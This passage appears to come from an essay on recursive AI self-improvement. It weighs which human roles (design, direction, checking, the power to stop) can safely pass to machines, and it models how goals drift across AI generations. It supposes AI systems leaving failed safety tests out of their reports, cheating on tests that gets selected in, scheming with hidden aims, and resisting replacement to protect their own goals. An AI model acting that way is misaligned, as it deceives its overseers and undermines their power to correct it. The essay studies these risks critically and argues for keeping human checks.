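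| Role | What passing the design threshold shows | What people would need before giving the role up |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the design work | Machines do it better | Enough practice to stay competent in the other roles |
| Choosing the direction | Nothing | Good reason to think the machines' aims match their own |
| Checking the results | Nothing about whether the machines' reports are true | Evidence of accuracy that doesn't come from the machines themselves |
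| Holding the power to stop | Nothing | Confidence that neither this generation nor any later one will go badly wrong |

Skill at designing AI isn't evidence of good aims. Suppose two machines get the same top score in a contest to design better AI. One learned in training to do what its makers want, and the other learned to get high scores. They behave the same way during the contest, and differ only when the second machine finds a way to raise its score that its makers would hate.

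More intelligence wouldn't necessarily fix this. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI systems may one day rewrite themselves freely, but not necessarily in ways people would like. Some people become kinder as they learn more, but a serial killer who became cleverer and more disciplined might just become more dangerous.

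A design contest judges only the design, so it doesn't show whether a machine's reports about its work can be trusted. A machine could build an excellent successor and leave a failed safety test out of its report. As machines get better at design, fewer people can spot such an omission.

People may also stop checking without formally giving up the role. Good joked in 1962 that people would accept machines' political advice if it was sensible and came in impressive enough boxes. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines a judge deciding on bail after an AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk, and doubts that the judge would ever overrule it. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar kind of case, engineers will find it much harder to reject a superhuman AI's argument about an even more capable AI.

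*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who describes AI as improving itself autonomously should specify how much people are still involved and where. This is good advice because "humans in the loop" could describe a team that chooses every experiment or one engineer who approves the AI's choices with little scrutiny.

### The pressure to leave early

Suppose making a new AI system takes 100 days of work. Machines then do 90 percent of that work 100 times faster, while people still choose the direction and check the results at their old speed. The machines' share falls from 90 days to less than one, but the people's share still takes ten.

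| Arrangement | Days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 100 | None |
| Machines do 90% of the work 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9 times |
| The machines become ten times faster again | 10.1 | 10 times |
| Instead, people halve the time they take | 5.9 | 17 times |
| Machines do everything 100 times faster | 1 | 100 times |

People used to account for a tenth of the time and now account for more than nine tenths. Halving the checks would save far more time than using machines ten times as fast. Genewein and colleagues expect the same in the wider economy, where tasks that still require people would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

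Severin Field, who led the interviews with 25 AI researchers, writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that they expected AI to start as a tool, become a collaborator, and finally run whole research projects alone. In that last phase, results would improve when people stopped supervising. The pessimists thought companies would then have every reason to remove people entirely, while the optimists thought people could still set the goals.

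The example exaggerates the pressure in one respect. If each system also needs a three-month training run that nobody can shorten, removing the people cuts the total only from about 101 days to 91. The people could also do much of their checking during the run.

Human checks take time, but keeping the power to stop the AI causes no delay unless someone uses it. Wanting to move faster is therefore a reason to cut checks, but not to give up that power. However, people who no longer check the AI's work may not know when to stop it.

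It also matters who controls a model that can do AI research. Of the 20 researchers who told Field what they expected companies to do with such models, only four expected a public release. If a company keeps the model internal and gives no outside evaluators access, only the people who gain most from its speed can stop it.

### Goals over fifty generations

Suppose machines do everything, and each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing on the intended goals to the next. The chance that the goals survive fifty generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Fifty generations would take 25 years at six months each, or about four years at one month each.

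This calculation assumes that every generation has the same chance of failure, whatever happened before. But one training method might work for every generation or have a flaw that affects them all. If a method were equally likely to have no risk of failure or a 2 percent risk in each generation, the average risk for the first generation would still be 1 percent, but the chance of all fifty generations succeeding would be 68 percent. A long run of successes would also be evidence that the method was sound.

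The risk could also rise as the systems become more capable and harder to understand. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how selection and inheritance can preserve or amplify safety problems. If cheating raises a system's test scores, developers who keep the highest-scoring version will tend to keep the cheating too.

Checking changes the result more than any of this:

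| Assumption | Chance that the fiftieth successor has the intended goals |
|---|---|
| A 1% risk each time, with no checks | 61% |
| The same, but the risk grows by a twentieth with each generation | 12% |
| A 1% risk each time, and checks catch half the failures before release | 78% |
| A 1% risk each time, and checks catch nine in ten | 95% |
| No checks before release, but people have an even chance in each generation of noticing lost goals and restoring them | 98% |

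The last row shows that even mediocre checks work well if people get many chances to notice a fault and can return to an earlier system. But this requires that they keep the earlier system, can switch off the current one, and have an even chance of noticing the fault however clever the faulty system is. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, especially if each generation of AI checks the next.

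If each generation is one of the 100-day projects above, fifty generations take 545 days with people involved and 50 days without them. Stepping back saves about 16 months, but if human checks would have caught nine in ten failures, it also lowers the chance of keeping the intended goals from 95 percent to 61 percent.

### Trusting a designer nobody can predict

People who hand over AI design to a smarter designer have to trust it without knowing what it will do, but they may still have grounds for that trust. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who knew how it searched through possible games could be confident that it was trying to win, although they couldn't predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that we can predict the consequences of such a program's moves better than the moves themselves.

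Like Deep Blue's programmers, an AI designing a smarter successor couldn't predict in detail what its creation would do. It would have to reason about the successor in general terms. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge.

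Standard rational choice theory is little help here. It requires an agent to predict the likely results of each option, and the results of building a smarter successor depend on actions the agent can't predict. Researchers therefore studied agents that rely on formal proofs. Such an agent doesn't have to predict its successor's actions if it can prove that all of them will be safe.

Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle to this in 2013:

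1. Agent A acts only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe.
2. A wants to build a smarter agent, B, that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
3. A can't predict what B will do. It knows only that B will have proved each of its actions safe.
4. To approve B, A has to show that if these axioms prove an action safe, it really is safe.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, prevents this. A consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic can prove "if we can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.
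6. A therefore can't approve B in general. It would have to prove each of B's actions safe itself, which means knowing in advance what they are.

A could give B a weaker set of axioms, because a stronger set can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But B would then have to give its own successor an even weaker set. If A started with fifty axioms to spare and each generation gave up one, the fiftieth successor could not approve a successor of its own.

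Nobody builds AI systems like this, and MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Developers judge neural networks by testing them, which avoids Löb's theorem but doesn't guarantee anything about untested situations. The result matters mainly because it shows that even a perfectly logical machine can't justify trusting its successor solely on the grounds that they reason in the same way.

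The computer scientist Nada Amin suggests a more modest use of proofs in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. Each change a system makes to itself would have to come with a proof that the change preserves certain properties. If a simple program that the system couldn't alter checked each proof, people would not have to trust the system's judgement in general. But this method could protect only properties that somebody had stated exactly, and nobody has done that for "serves people well".

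Automatic checking also has a limit. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether the change is an improvement. Developers can still test particular changes. More relevant in practice is the paper's survey of existing systems, which found that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems still depend on outside benchmarks and on tests that people designed.

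### Whether a machine would want a successor

Good remarked in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, makes the full argument. Salib points out that people worry about more capable AI because its goals may differ from theirs, and that an AI about to create a more capable AI would have the same reason to worry. He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, whether or not it feels anything.

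He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and is considering building a better AI. If it gives the successor a different goal, the two will compete for metal. If it copies its own goal, and that goal is to make as many clips as possible itself, they will still compete. Even if both train on exactly the same goal, they may learn different things from it. The first might come to value bending metal into clips, while the second might find that casting them is more efficient and come to value that. The first would then see the second as wasting metal.

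Real systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In one experiment Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were always scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

Salib thinks an AI's willingness to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, understanding the risk, and aligning the improved version. In three of the six possible orders, the AI immediately improves itself up to the limit. In all three, it learns to align its successors before it understands why it needs to, which he considers very unlikely. He expects the AI to understand the risk first and solve alignment last. Progress would then stall for a while around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

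Models that object to building their successors may not be able to prevent it. Companies decide what to train, and if one model refused to work on its successor, they could retrain it or use another. A model that cares only about finishing its current task would have no reason to resist being replaced. Models already do much of the work on their successors, so any reluctance has not stopped them.

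Salib's pause would also be less reassuring than it sounds. An AI that paused would be protecting its own goals, and once it knew how to pass them on, it would go ahead whether or not people shared them. If it could enforce its refusal, people would already have lost some of their control over AI development. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* assumes that early mistakes are inevitable and sets out research on how to build agents that cooperate while programmers correct them. Such an agent would be more useful than one that resists all change, including repairs.

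### Conditions for handing over

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers one of the most important handovers, that of alignment research to AI. His milestone is an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This is a better condition than the design threshold for giving up some of the checking, because it requires skill at finding out whether AI systems have the right goals.

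Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating this research safely. But they may be unable to judge the work, the AI systems doing it may pursue hidden aims, or the project may run short of resources. He would start with experiments on existing models, because their results give clearer feedback than conceptual arguments about systems nobody has built. Progress there could then help with the conceptual work.

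*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan of this kind, in which developers first confirm that their research agents are not "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent that sometimes cheats on a task is not scheming by that definition, so it could pass the test and still produce research that people shouldn't rely on.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggested that work on capability may be inherently easier to automate than work on alignment. Developers can measure capability by fairly objective results, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. They have to judge alignment by human opinion, which may be wrong, and they might not recover from a failure. If the commenter is right, machines will probably pass the design threshold before anyone has an alignment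 MVP. However hard people work on alignment, they will then have to delay using those machines if they want the MVP ready in time.

Conitzer thinks that fully automating alignment research is a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does it would be the last piece of alignment work people ever did. If they got it wrong, nobody would be left to correct it. This is a strong objection to a complete and permanent handover, but a much weaker one if people keep checking the automated researcher and can replace it. Conitzer also welcomes help from AI.

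At an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI, and included making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

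Conitzer thought the conditions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. A stronger version of today's AI might stay mostly on computers. A more powerful AI might run robot factories but still reason in ways people could follow. Or AI might come to understand the world in terms people can't grasp, in which case asking people for guidance would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

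In that last case, people could not meaningfully choose the direction because they would not understand the options. They might still be able to judge whether they liked the results. A dog whose owner has moved to Japan can show that it is miserable there, but this helps only if the owner is willing and able to move back.

Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a more orderly scheme in September 2026. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes its five levels:

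| Level | What the AI does | What people have given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvements that engineers designed | Routine work |
| 2 | Chooses how to improve itself | Some of the design |
| 3 and 4 | Decides what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after release | More of the design and some of the direction |
| 5 | Keeps refining the methods for improving AI | Design of the process itself |

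The last column is an interpretation in terms of the four roles. The levels measure how independently an AI improves itself, not how well. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a system that builds reusable skills for robots while its underlying AI model stays unchanged, and places it at the first three levels. Such a system is far from the design threshold. An AI could reach level 5 and still design worse successors than people would.

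The scale also doesn't specify a level at which people give up the power to stop the AI. A level 5 AI could work under inspectors who can switch it off at any time, or with no supervision. The researchers do call for verified testing environments, so that developers can establish that an update is safe and beneficial before releasing it. CNA reports that the researchers gave no timetable.

### The work that disease would leave

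If people waited to step back until machines passed the disease test, they would keep working for much longer. Good expected medicine to make giant strides every month once machines took over the hard problems, and he worried that eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation. Anthropic was more cautious in *When AI builds itself*. In a passage that Conitzer quotes, it says that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

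Trials need willing people as well as time. In the earlier example, about 12 drugs had to enter trials for each one that reached patients. If Phase I takes 50 people, Phase II 200 and Phase III 1,500, each approved drug requires about 4,600 volunteers, including those who test the drugs that fail. New drugs for 500 diseases would then require 2.3 million volunteers. If AI predicted so well that no drug failed, they would still require 875,000.

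Each of these people has to understand the risks, agree to take part and be free to leave. A machine could explain the trial better than a busy doctor, but it can't agree on the patient's behalf. Staff also have to examine the volunteers, give them the treatment and care for them if it makes them ill. Robots might eventually do much of this, although the paper that presents the five-level scale predicts that progress in robotics and scientific discovery will be harder than in software. Many patients would probably still want a person to look after them.

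Medicine already separates the four roles. Chemists design a drug, health services and patients decide which treatments they want, regulators judge the results, and independent committees can halt a trial. A company can't approve its own drugs, however good its chemists are. The reasons for keeping these roles separate would still apply if machines replaced the chemists.

The disease test is therefore a poor guide to when people should stop designing AI, since they could hand over that work decades before the last trial ended. It is more useful for judging when they can stop checking the machines' work. If the machines' predictions about thousands of drugs kept matching what happened to patients, people would have good evidence that they could rely on the machines' medical reports, but much less evidence that they could rely on the machines' reports about their own successors.

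Someone would also have to decide what counts as a disease. Genewein and colleagues note that even superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing, and people disagree about whether ageing is a disease. Some deaf people do not want a cure for deafness, so an AI that could provide one would still have to ask deaf people whether they wanted it.
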